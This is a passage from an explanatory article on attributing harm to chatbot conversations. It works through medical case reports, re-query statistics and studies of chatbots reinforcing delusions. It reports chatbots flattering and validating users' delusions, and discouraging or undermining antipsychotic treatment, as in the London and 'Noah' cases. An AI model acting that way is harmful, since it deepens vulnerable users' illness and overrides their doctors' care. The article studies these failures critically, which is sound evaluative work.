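The logs establish the first two links: a conversation took place, and Pierre and colleagues can quote what the chatbot wrote. They argue from this that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions, whereas a television is only a passive object of delusion when a patient believes the newsreader is sending messages.

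Readers have to take part of this on trust, because the report has only short quotations and gives no times or message counts. They can't compare the number of warnings with the number of encouraging replies. They also can't tell whether the patient already believed, when she typed her first message about her brother, that he had left something for her to find, though timestamps might have helped with that.

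In a psychosis case there is no chemical to buy and swallow, so the third link, that the person acted on the answer, has to mean something like adopting a belief or staying up all night to pursue it.

The fifth link is the weakest because the case has several confounders, other factors that could have produced the same injury. Pierre and colleagues list her mood disorder, the stimulant, the lost sleep and her magical thinking, but not venlafaxine, although antidepressants can set off mania in some patients. They think the illness was either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis driven by lack of sleep and behavioural activation.

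They also acknowledge that the chatbot's role might be "more coincidental than causal" if chatbots only feed delusions that people already have. In their view, the second admission supports that possibility, because those delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. The abstract omits this and lists her continued immersive use of chatbots alongside the medication changes as background to the relapse, so someone who read only the abstract would probably take the second episode as further evidence that the chatbot contributed to her delusions.

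The second episode does not clearly support either view. In both episodes she was short of sleep, taking methylphenidate and venlafaxine, off antipsychotics and using ChatGPT. Strong encouragement from the chatbot is documented only in the first, so the sleep loss and the drugs are better candidates for why she became psychotic at all. But the delusion that returned was the one she had developed with GPT-4o, and an old delusion may need less encouragement than a new one. The conversation probably shaped her first psychosis and may well have strengthened it, but there is much less reason to think she would have stayed well without it.

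Another gap is that Pierre and colleagues don't explain why they wrote up this case, though they mention their clinical experience with others. They may have chosen it because its logs were the best or the most striking.

### A delayed diagnosis

A transient ischaemic attack is a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. It causes temporary stroke symptoms and needs urgent treatment because a full stroke may follow. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who began having episodes of double vision after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat.

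He first contacted the doctor who had performed the procedure. That doctor told him the symptoms were harmless after-effects and advised him to see a general practitioner or go to an emergency department if they came back. When they did, he already suspected a stroke, but he consulted ChatGPT 3.5, hoping for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. Relieved by the answer, he stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The hospital found numbness and clumsiness in his left hand, which cleared within an hour of his admission to the stroke unit. Scans showed no sign of a stroke, and he went home after two days with no lasting deficit.

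The report reproduces the decisive exchange. The man asked whether visual disturbance was possible after catheter ablation, the type of procedure he had undergone. He didn't mention a stroke or say that he had the symptom himself. ChatGPT answered that it was possible, listed some causes, told him it was important to inform his doctor, and said that most such disturbances are temporary. When Saenger and colleagues asked instead whether the symptom could be a stroke, ChatGPT urged immediate medical attention.

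The abstract refers to an "erroneous ChatGPT diagnosis", but the printed excerpt, which has a few cuts, contains a fairly accurate answer to a general question and no diagnosis. The answer's reassuring last sentence was dangerous for this particular man. He may also have felt that he had already followed the advice to tell his doctor.

Without ChatGPT, the man might have remembered the instruction to go to hospital if his symptoms returned. He might equally have relied on his doctor's first opinion, or searched the web until he found something comforting. ChatGPT's answer probably contributed to the delay, but so did a doctor's reassurance and the man's wish to stay at home.

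### Two young patients

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a mild fever and a racing heart, heard the voices of ancestors and politicians, and had grandiose delusions. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that a crush returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

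Extensive tests found no underlying physical disease. Her manic symptoms resolved over three weeks of intensive treatment at home, including an antipsychotic. About two months after she first came to hospital, she had a depressive episode and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

The account of the conversation comes from the parents rather than the patient's memory, so the first two links are fairly secure, although Aquilina doesn't name the chatbot. The fifth link is weak. The girl had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms and a family history of mood disorder. She was under pressure at school, had been romantically rejected, probably had a virus, and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Bipolar disorder could explain the mania even if the chatbot played no part. A report that ended with the mania would have missed the depressive episode, which supports Murad and colleagues'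 question about length of follow-up.

Causation could also run the other way. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, and that the chatbot then worsens their condition. Someone becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, and a chatbot is available at any hour. In the girl's case, the messages began long before the week of obvious illness, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but mood disorders can develop slowly.

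Lost sleep needs particular care, because it can be a confounder or one of the steps by which a chatbot does harm. The girl said later that she would stay up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. If she lost sleep she needed, the conversation may have contributed to the mania regardless of what the bot wrote. The woman in San Francisco lost sleep in both ways, first because of her job and then during a sleepless night she spent with ChatGPT. A report that only lists "sleep deprivation" among the risk factors omits what kept the patient awake, which is the detail an investigator most needs.

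*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already psychotic before the chatbot became involved. He believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone, he had improved only a little and was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called "Noah". According to the report, Noah repeatedly validated his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

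The injury in this case is a failed treatment, and the causal chain runs from the conversation to missed doses to the lack of improvement. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the missed doses a "likely contributor" and concede that the patient's lack of insight could also have played a part. They don't name the product or describe reading any messages. They also report no blood level of the drug, which might have shown whether he was taking it.

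His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, and over about three months he held his delusions less firmly. But he was also attending weekly education sessions, joining a support group and using the chatbot less, so it is unclear which change helped. The safety plan he agreed with his doctors included deleting his chat history. This may have been sound treatment, but it also destroyed the best evidence of what Noah had told him, which could have been preserved by saving a copy first.

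### Physical injury, and physical benefit

Case reports of physical injury linked to chatbots seem to be rarer than psychiatric ones. One 2026 claim of serious physical injury comes from a lawsuit. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* summarises a complaint by a Florida pastor, who alleges that he followed ChatGPT's advice to stay largely immobile, delayed seeking care as he got worse, and suffered a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. OpenAI disputes the broader allegations.

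Immobility can certainly lead to clots. One of the case reports that Riley and colleagues hold up as a model describes a 31-year-old man who had a clot after prolonged PlayStation sessions. It is uncertain whether ChatGPT led to the immobility. A legal complaint sets out one party's case and, unlike a case report, does not have to list other diagnoses or rival causes.

Doctors also publish reports in which a chatbot helped the patient. Alami, Soboh and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence as a First Responder in Adolescent Testicular Torsion*, describe a 15-year-old boy who was alone at home with sudden testicular pain. ChatGPT told him to get urgent help, he reached hospital within about two hours, and surgeons saved the testicle. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes a man in his early sixties who mistook the symptoms of a heart attack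 for toothache and tiredness until he typed them into an AI system. The case presentation identifies the system only as "commercially available".

Reports of benefit need the same five links, with a benefit in place of the injury, and are open to the same doubts as reports of harm. The boy, for example, might have told a parent an hour later anyway. Counting the two kinds of report can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good, because doctors write up the cases they find striking.

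### The causal words in the titles

Many people who hear of a case report will see only its title, so the causal word in the title matters. The table adds the bromism case and the London case. Shah and Morrin (2026) describe the London case in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. They had a transcript from the patient, whose mania followed heavy drug use.

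| Case | Who supplied the conversation | Version | Confounders and other causes | Objective proof of injury | Wording in the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromism | Nobody | ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, inferred from the timeline | His own plan to give up chloride; a very restrictive diet | Blood bromide of 1700 mg/L | "influenced by" |
| Delayed diagnosis (Saenger and colleagues) | The patient's chat log, with an excerpt printed | ChatGPT 3.5 | A doctor's reassurance; his wish to avoid hospital | Brief deficit on examination; clear scans; length of delay from his own account | "caused by" |
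| San Francisco (Pierre and colleagues) | Not stated; the authors reviewed her logs | GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | Lost sleep, stimulant, antidepressant, mood disorder, magical thinking | No laboratory test; two hospital admissions | "AI-associated" |
| 13-year-old (Aquilina) | Her parents, who found the log | Product not named | Probable virus, insomnia, energy drinks, family history, bipolar disorder | No laboratory test; examination and hospital care | "AI-associated" |
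| 19-year-old (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Nobody, as far as the report shows | Product not named | Existing psychosis, lack of insight | Symptoms under clinical care; no drug level | None |
| London (Shah and Morrin) | The patient | ChatGPT-4o | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol, lost sleep, stress | No laboratory test; compulsory admission | "corroborated by" |

"Caused by" is too strong for ChatGPT's role in the delayed diagnosis. The phrase isn't strictly false, since a contributing cause is still a cause, but the title names only ChatGPT and omits the doctor who had already told the man not to worry. "After reassurance from a doctor and ChatGPT" would be accurate.

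"Influenced by", in the title of the bromism report, is about the right strength, since the conversation more likely than not contributed if the man's account is roughly correct. The title omits that condition, which "reportedly influenced by" would have covered.

The two titles with "AI-associated" are harder to judge. To an epidemiologist, an association means that two things occur together more often than chance would produce, which one patient can't show. In everyday use, the word just means that the psychosis and the chatbot use went together, which is true of both cases. It is even a little cautious for the San Francisco case, given what the logs contain. But "AI-associated psychosis" sounds like the name of a disease, although Olisaeloka and colleagues stress that it is a provisional description and not a formal diagnosis.

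Palaniyappan and Krishnadas avoid the problem by joining the three nouns in their title with "and". They make their claim about a likely contributor in the text, where they can qualify it.

The phrase "corroborated by" fits its evidence best. It describes what the chatbot wrote about the patient's beliefs, which Shah and Morrin could check against the transcript, and the same title attributes the illness itself to drugs. The strength of the wording has little to do with the strength of the evidence. The strongest phrase describes the case with the mildest outcome, in which the patient's own doctor had given him much the same reassurance as the chatbot.

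### What a chatbot case report should add

Journals could fix much of this without a new system. Riley and colleagues say that authors can adapt CARE to include details specific to a specialty, and *Writing a Case Report or Case Series* describes a modified checklist that the journal *Clinical Case Reports* already uses. Five additions would cover most of the gaps in the six cases:

1. The product, the model version and the approximate date of the conversation, with a note on how the authors know. If privacy rules out the date, the version is the part to keep.
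2. Who supplied the conversation, in what form, and how much of it the authors read. A phrase such as "review of her chatlogs" could mean every message or a dozen screenshots.
3. The user's exact question and the chatbot's exact answer at the point that matters, including any warning. Saenger and colleagues come closest to this, and it is why a reader can disagree with their title.
4. Any custom instructions, saved memories or other chats that might have affected the answer, or a statement that the authors couldn't check. Shah and Morrin include such a statement, noting that a separate chat they hadn't seen might have influenced the chatbot's tone.
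5. The chatbot's place on the CARE timeline, next to the first symptom, the nights of lost sleep, the drugs started or stopped, and whatever the person is supposed to have done because of the answer.

Some of this has to come from the patient's history. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models a patient uses, for what, how often, and how that use affects their work and relationships. Olisaeloka and colleagues would also ask how much the patient trusts the chatbot or treats it as human, and whether the use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress. The last question bears directly on the fifth link.

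The third addition poses the greatest risk to privacy, because a chat log may reveal far more about a patient's life than a blood result does, including a dead brother's history or a classmate's name. Two or three decisive exchanges, with the names removed, will usually be enough for readers. Consent to a case report should cover those quotations specifically, and a patient who has been psychotic should see them after recovery, before the journal prints them. Under Riley and colleagues' rule, a guardian consents when a child is too young to do so. It would be reasonable to ask a 13-year-old as well, since the messages are hers.

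## Repeating the question and testing whether people follow the advice

When nobody has the transcript, an investigator can ask a chatbot the alleged question again. This re-query helps test the second link, that the chatbot said the thing alleged. Experiments with volunteers help test the third link, that the person acted on it. Both methods measure what chatbots or people tend to do, so they do not directly show what happened in a particular conversation.

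### The bromism re-query

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning. ChatGPT also did not ask why they wanted to know, and they presume a medical professional would have asked.

The man's account is more believable because ChatGPT 3.5 could bring up bromide, but this doesn't prove that it did so for him. The doctors' question, as they report it, does not mention food, and bromide is a reasonable answer to a question about chemistry. Their result therefore can't show whether he got a harmless answer or a dangerous one. Asking again with the word "eat" in the question would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

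They also don't report how many times they asked, which affects how much the hit is worth.

### How much a few tries can show

The hit rate is the share of answers that would contain the alleged content if someone asked the same question repeatedly under the same conditions. If the doctors asked once and got a hit, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. At the lower end, the chance of a hit on the first try would be 1 in 40. The upper end is 100% because a model that always mentioned bromide would also have produced a hit. The re-query therefore rules out only that bromide was a very rare answer. If they had asked ten times and got one hit, the interval would run from about 0.3% to 45%.

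Misses work in a similar way. If the hit rate is p, the chance of n misses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the misses still allow:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 tries this upper bound is 13.9%, so 20 harmless answers in a row are compatible with a model that gives the dangerous answer about one time in seven. In the table, the ranges are two-sided 95% intervals for hits and one-sided 95% bounds for misses.

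| Result | Hit rates it allows |
|---|---|
| 1 hit in 1 try | 2.5% to 100% |
| 5 hits in 20 tries | 8.7% to 49.1% |
| 0 hits in 1 try | up to 95% |
| 0 hits in 20 tries | up to 13.9% |
| 0 hits in 100 tries | up to 3.0% |
| 0 hits in 300 tries | up to 1.0% |

A bad answer that appears only 1% of the time can still matter when many people ask the question. If 10,000 people ask and 1% of the answers recommend a poison, about 100 people get the bad answer. An investigator who repeats the question 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, but the people who are hospitalized will come largely from those 100. A low rate in testing therefore doesn't make it unlikely that a particular patient got the bad answer.

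This arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent and match the original conditions. It accounts only for random variation, so if the conditions differ from the original, 300 tries will give a precise estimate of the wrong rate.

### Single messages and long conversations

The patient's wording is often the first detail to be lost, and it can change the chatbot's answer. In the delayed diagnosis that Saenger and colleagues describe, ChatGPT gave a reassuring answer when the question left out the word "stroke" and an urgent one when the question included it.

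The earlier conversation can matter just as much, and the best evidence on this comes from research on psychosis. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested single messages. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type, covering delusions, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised communication, and paired each with a control message of similar length and structure but no psychotic content. In August 2025 they put all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians who didn't know which version had produced each answer rated how appropriate it was.

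Every version gave worse answers to psychotic messages than to control messages. When each version was analyzed separately, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for controls on free ChatGPT, 14 times as high on GPT-4o and 9 times as high on GPT-5 Auto. In a separate analysis that compared the versions with one another, the figure for free ChatGPT was about 26.

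The study's abstract describes that last figure as "25.84 times more likely", and Dolan (2026) repeats the claim in the headline *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. But the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 5% of control messages got a poor answer, the odds would be 1 to 19. Multiplying by 26 gives odds of 26 to 19, or a probability of 58%. That is about 12 times as high as 5%, which is still a very large difference.

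The study's great strength is its control messages, which show that the psychotic content drew the poor answers and that ChatGPT was not giving poor answers to everything. But the researchers sent each message only once to each version, so their results describe the 79 messages as a group and reveal little about how reliably any one of them draws a bad answer. OpenAI had also issued at least two newer versions of ChatGPT by the time the study appeared in March 2026, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

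The researchers also sent each message in a new, isolated session. Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that this may understate the problem, because language models tend to perform worse in long conversations.

Whether it does seems to depend on the model. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with the same long conversation. A researcher had played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. The researchers then sent each model 12 test messages with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116, plus four more messages with the full history only. Each model received GPT-5 Instant's replies in the same format as its own. Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true,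 and four safe ones, such as directing the user to outside support.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. Its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.31 and then 0.15. It denied being conscious when asked with no history, but described itself as "an emergent mind" when asked with the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast already had a risk score of 1.65 with no history, and its increase fell just short of statistical significance. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the history grew.

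Repeating the question in an empty chat would therefore have made GPT-4o look much safer than it was in a long conversation, and GPT-5.2 look less careful than it was. An investigator can't correct for this by assuming that long conversations always make responses worse.

The exact scores warrant caution, partly because Nicholls and colleagues collected one answer for each combination of model, message and history. When they collected five more for each of two combinations, Claude took the same position every time, while Grok affirmed suicidal ideas in four answers and hedged in one. The raters didn't know which model they were scoring, but they did know how much history it had received. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for covering only five models and using a loosely controlled script, in which the researcher adapted to the chatbot's replies. The loose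 script matters less for comparing the models, since all five received the same finished text.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), an analysis of real chat logs, suggests why conversation history has so much effect. The chatbot's own earlier replies were the strongest influence sustaining delusional content. People remember their own side of a conversation better than the other side, so an investigator who repeats the conversation using only what the patient remembers asking will leave out the chatbot's more influential replies.

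### Replaying a real conversation

Even a complete transcript doesn't guarantee that a replay will produce the same behaviour. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 people who reported psychological harm related to their chatbot use. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, let it write the next reply, and used another model to judge that reply.

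In the original conversations, 86.2% of the scored replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. When GPT-4o wrote new replies at the same points, 50.3% did. About 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o and the rest from other models, so this isn't a clean comparison of GPT-4o with itself. In earlier tests, the judging agreed with human annotators about 78% of the time.

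Moore and colleagues expected a large drop because they had selected these conversations for their harmful replies. An injury investigation involves much the same selection. Investigators repeat a question because a user has reported a bad answer, so the new answers will tend to look better than the original even if the chatbot has not changed.

The gap is wider with a newer model. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in only 15.6% of its replies to the same material, so replaying a GPT-4o conversation on GPT-5.4 mostly shows an investigator how GPT-5.4 behaves.

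A short extract from the conversation may not be enough either. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

### The app, the API and the date

Researchers often test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send messages to the model directly. Patients mostly use an app or a website, where the company may add instructions, filters and stored memory. The two routes can give very different results.

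Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, sent 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times each through the API and 100 times each through the public websites, for 30,000 answers in total. On the questions that clinicians had rated riskiest, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time on the websites. Repeating a question through the API could therefore produce the alleged answer about five times as often as a patient would have seen it. Across all the questions, however, Gemini answered directly slightly more often on its website than through the API.

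*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat interface. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. The difference was smaller and reversed for ChatGPT-5.

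The test date matters even when the model's name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API tests of ChatGPT-5 from October 2025 with another researcher's tests of the same endpoint that August. The model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and roughly the reverse in October. Someone who had a conversation in August and an investigator who tested a model with the same name in October could therefore give opposite descriptions of it that were both accurate.

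Sometimes the original model is no longer available at all. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, according to Nicholls and colleagues.

### A failed attempt on Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to AI-generated characters. Kentucky's attorney general is suing the company, alleging that in 2025 some of its chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes trying and failing to reproduce the alleged behaviour around October 2026.

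By then, the company had restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for responding to self-harm. The circumstances of the alleged conversations are unclear, so no one could match the characters or the earlier messages. The article doesn't give the number of attempts.

An attempt to reproduce the alleged behaviour by repeating the question is likely to fail if the allegations are false, and the new safeguards make failure likely even if they are true. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence either way. A successful attempt would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the behaviour was possible even with the safeguards in place.

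The complaint contains better evidence than anyone could now get by asking the chatbot the same question again. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot was aggressive, and the email recorded some of the chatbot's replies. It is only one user's record, but it was made at the time, and later changes to the product don't affect it.

### A sound re-query

Health researchers have a checklist that covers much of what a re-query report should contain. The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), published by the CHART Collaborative in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), has 12 items and 39 sub-items for studies of how well chatbots summarise medical evidence or give health advice. Its developers had reviewed 137 such studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic facts such as the date of the search, the number of chat sessions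 or the number of prompts.

Under CHART, researchers should state the name and version of the model and chatbot, with the date of release or last update. Its diagram has spaces for the dates, location and language of the queries, the number of sessions, the number of missing or invalid answers, and any discrepancies when researchers repeated the queries. The report of the bromism re-query leaves out almost all of this, but it was a brief aside in a case report published only four days after CHART.

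A checklist for reporting can't make the test conditions match the original ones. For an injury case, a sound procedure would look something like this:

1. Decide what counts as a hit, and how many tries to make, before asking anything. In the bromism case, mentioning bromide, mentioning it without a health warning and offering it as something to eat are three separate outcomes.
2. Take the wording from a surviving message if there is one. Otherwise test several versions based on the person's account, including one that mentions eating and one that doesn't, and report them separately.
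3. Use the same product, version, subscription and route as the person did. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of vegetarian and vegan diet advice that followed CHART, took this approach by comparing the products people actually use, in a recorded configuration, instead of the underlying models alone. If the original version has gone, the report should state that it tested a different system.
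4. Open a separate session for every try, with memory and personalisation off. Cantor and colleagues used an isolated browser session for each run so that earlier questions could not affect later answers.
5. If any of the original conversation survives, run a second series that includes it, with the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. Do the same for saved memories.
6. Make enough tries to support the conclusion. It takes 59 misses in a row to rule out a hit rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%.
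7. Ask a control question too. For bromism, this could be a question about cutting down on salt that doesn't mention chloride. If bromide never comes up, the mention of chloride probably matters.
8. Save every answer in full, including refusals and errors, and publish the text where possible. The public dataset from Shen and colleagues' study has the clinicians' ratings but not the messages or answers, so readers have to request the text before they can check a rating.
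9. Report every series, including those that found nothing.

Including the original conversation, as in step 5, exposes a patient's messages to a company again. Moore and colleagues removed names and other identifiers with software, and then eight members of the team checked the text by hand. They kept their main test to about 20 messages partly because they could not reliably anonymise longer histories. Researchers can repeat a one-line question about chloride without this problem, but the re-query that best matches a long conversation also exposes the most about the patient.

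### Whether people follow wrong advice

Even a transcript full of dangerous advice doesn't establish the third link, because people often ignore advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to read 15 short exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. The chatbot's advice was accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five, and the exchanges also varied in tone and in whether they carried a disclaimer. For each exchange, people rated how far they agreed that the advice was accurate, that the chatbot sounded confident, that they would follow the advice and that they would seek a second opinion.

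The results below are for the five pieces of inaccurate advice. The scale for willingness to follow the advice runs from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), with 4 as neutral.

| Subject | Tone | Disclaimer | Thought it accurate | Would follow it (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Tentative | No | 27.0% | 3.75 |
| Rash | Confident | No | 21.7% | 2.87 |
| Headache with visual disturbance | Tentative | No | 35.7% | 3.71 |
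| Heartburn | Confident | Yes | 11.3% | 2.44 |
| Child with high fever | Confident | No | 17.4% | 2.54 |

On average, about 23% of people thought a given piece of inaccurate advice was accurate. Average willingness to follow it was 3.1, compared with 5.1 for the accurate advice. Most people were suspicious of the inaccurate advice, but even a small minority of a chatbot's users can be a lot of people.

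The two tentative pieces of bad advice did better than the three confident ones. The advice on headaches suggested that the cause was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The advice on heartburn was to "just ignore it". Tentative wording may make bad advice more believable, but each of the five exchanges was about a different complaint, so the difference could also come from the subject. Across all 15 exchanges, people tended to rate the chatbot as confident whether or not its wording was tentative.

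The results on disclaimers were also mixed. With a disclaimer, between 50% and 89% of people said they would seek a second opinion, depending on the exchange. Without one, between 41% and about 88% said they would. The 89% came from the heartburn advice, which most people had already recognised as wrong, so the disclaimer may have added nothing. A disclaimer in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the user was cautious about the advice.

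Denecke and Gabarron call the study exploratory, and it can't show that tone or disclaimers caused any of these differences. They did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, and the wording of the disclaimers differed. They also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without having a clinician check it.

The bigger difficulty for attribution is that the survey's participants, none of whom had chest pain, were predicting their own behaviour in imaginary situations. Saenger and colleagues' patient had real symptoms and hoped for good news, so unlike the participants, he had a reason to accept a comforting answer. The bromism case is even less like the survey, because the man had to buy an unusual chemical and keep eating it for three months.

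A stronger experiment would randomly assign people to receive good advice, bad advice or none, vary the tone and the disclaimer separately, and record what people did. Researchers can't let anyone act on dangerous advice, so they would have to substitute a harmless task, such as choosing a product in a mock shop, and correct the advice afterwards. The results would still apply to real poisonings only by analogy.

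### From a group to one person

Suppose such an experiment found that 30% of people who received the bad advice chose the dangerous product, compared with 10% of people who received no advice. Of every 30 people who chose the product after receiving the advice, at most 10 would have chosen it anyway, so the advice made the difference for at least two thirds of them. An investigator who knew nothing else about one of these people could conclude that the advice was more likely than not a necessary cause of the choice. The same holds whenever the advice more than doubles the share of people who choose the product.

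But investigators usually know something else about the person. The man with bromism had already decided to give up chloride, so he was surely more likely than an average volunteer to try a strange substitute without ChatGPT. If 25% of people like him would have tried one anyway, and 30% would try one after reading the advice, the guaranteed share falls from two thirds to one sixth. The true share could be higher if the advice also deterred some people, but the experiment could no longer show that the advice was more likely than not to have mattered.

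It is hard to tell which group a person belongs to. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between trust in the advice and age, gender, health literacy or previous use of chatbots for medical advice. With only 115 participants, they could easily have missed a modest link, and they did not ask about anything like a fixed conviction about diet.

Group results are most useful as a starting estimate, which evidence about the person can then raise or lower. In the bromism case, an order confirmation would count for more than any experiment of this kind. If it showed that the man bought the sodium bromide before he first asked ChatGPT about chloride, the answer could not have led him to buy it.

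## Chat transcripts and how courts use them

A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote to one person, which may differ from what it tends to write when the question is repeated. With a genuine transcript, an investigator can usually establish the first two links, that a conversation took place and that the chatbot said the thing alleged. People then argue about whether the conversation made any difference, as they did in the London case, where Shah and Morrin could quote the chatbot at length.

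### The London case

A man in his 30s came to an emergency department with his partner and a friend, who were worried by a week of abnormal behaviour. It began after a recreational event where he took about 10 g of dried psilocybin mushrooms and some in liquid form, about 1 g of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. He had since slept about five hours in six nights. He had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He was euphoric, talked fast and jumped between subjects. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that it should be studied because it was linked to AI.

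He had also been talking intensely to ChatGPT-4o for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". Doctors prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine, but he declined it, citing the chatbot's advice. They then detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and the grandiose ideas faded. He later spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private unit. He was mildly manic there at first, stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice, and recovered without it.

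The transcript he gave his doctors begins after the drug use and runs until he was in the emergency department waiting to be detained. He first asked about magic mushrooms and how they could "unleash" his potential. ChatGPT stressed the benefits and only briefly cautioned him about the risks. As his ideas grew, it agreed with most of them. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it wrote, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It added that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. His doctors found that he had limited insight, mostly into his insomnia. ChatGPT also recommended supplements, discouraged him from taking the olanzapine, and suggested how to brand and promote his revelations.

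Some of the chatbot's advice was sensible. It told the user not to leave his job without a plan, to get enough sleep, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. It agreed that he had created a parallel universe, but only in the sense that his perception had shifted.

Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution to his illness "speculative" and think the drugs were the likelier cause. He had also lost a great deal of sleep and was under stress from work, gambling debts and a bereavement. The order of events supports their view, because the transcript starts after the event where he took the drugs, so nothing in it can have led him to take them. In their abstract they make a slightly stronger claim, that the case "demonstrates" that chatbots may reinforce delusions and impair insight. The transcript proves that ChatGPT endorsed his beliefs, but it is an inference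 that this strengthened them, based partly on what his partner noticed and partly on his own account after recovery. He described becoming dependent on the chatbot's feedback and ignoring his family, friends and doctors.

The evidence that the chatbot played a part is better for his refusal of olanzapine than for his mania. The advice is in the transcript, the refusal is in the medical notes, and he connected the two himself at the time. But people with mania often refuse medication, and he rejected the same drug again weeks later, after he had agreed to restrict his use of chatbots. He had also accepted it once he was on the ward, so he probably missed little treatment because of the first refusal. The conversation may well have contributed to the first refusal without doing him much lasting harm.

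The transcript contains no request for ChatGPT to be supportive or to answer in a particular way, though Shah and Morrin acknowledge that a separate chat might have contained one. They also call the transcript "complete", which can only mean that they had all of this one conversation.

### What a transcript can settle

A transcript can show the exact wording of an answer, including any warning, and timestamps can show when the person received it. An investigator can then tell whether the answer came before or after a purchase, a first symptom or a missed dose. If the man with bromism had kept his transcript, it might have shown whether he mentioned eating the salt substitute and whether ChatGPT mentioned cleaning.

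A transcript can also show who raised an idea first. The man in London asked about the parallel universe before ChatGPT wrote anything about it, so the chatbot developed that idea but did not introduce it. This matters for blame but doesn't settle causation, because encouragement can still cause a person to act on their own idea.

A person's beliefs are harder to infer from a transcript, because people type things they don't mean, as jokes, tests or fiction. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of donated logs, describes a participant who started out writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. The messages before and after that change could look much alike. A transcript also doesn't prove that the person read to the end of a long answer, where the warning often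 is.

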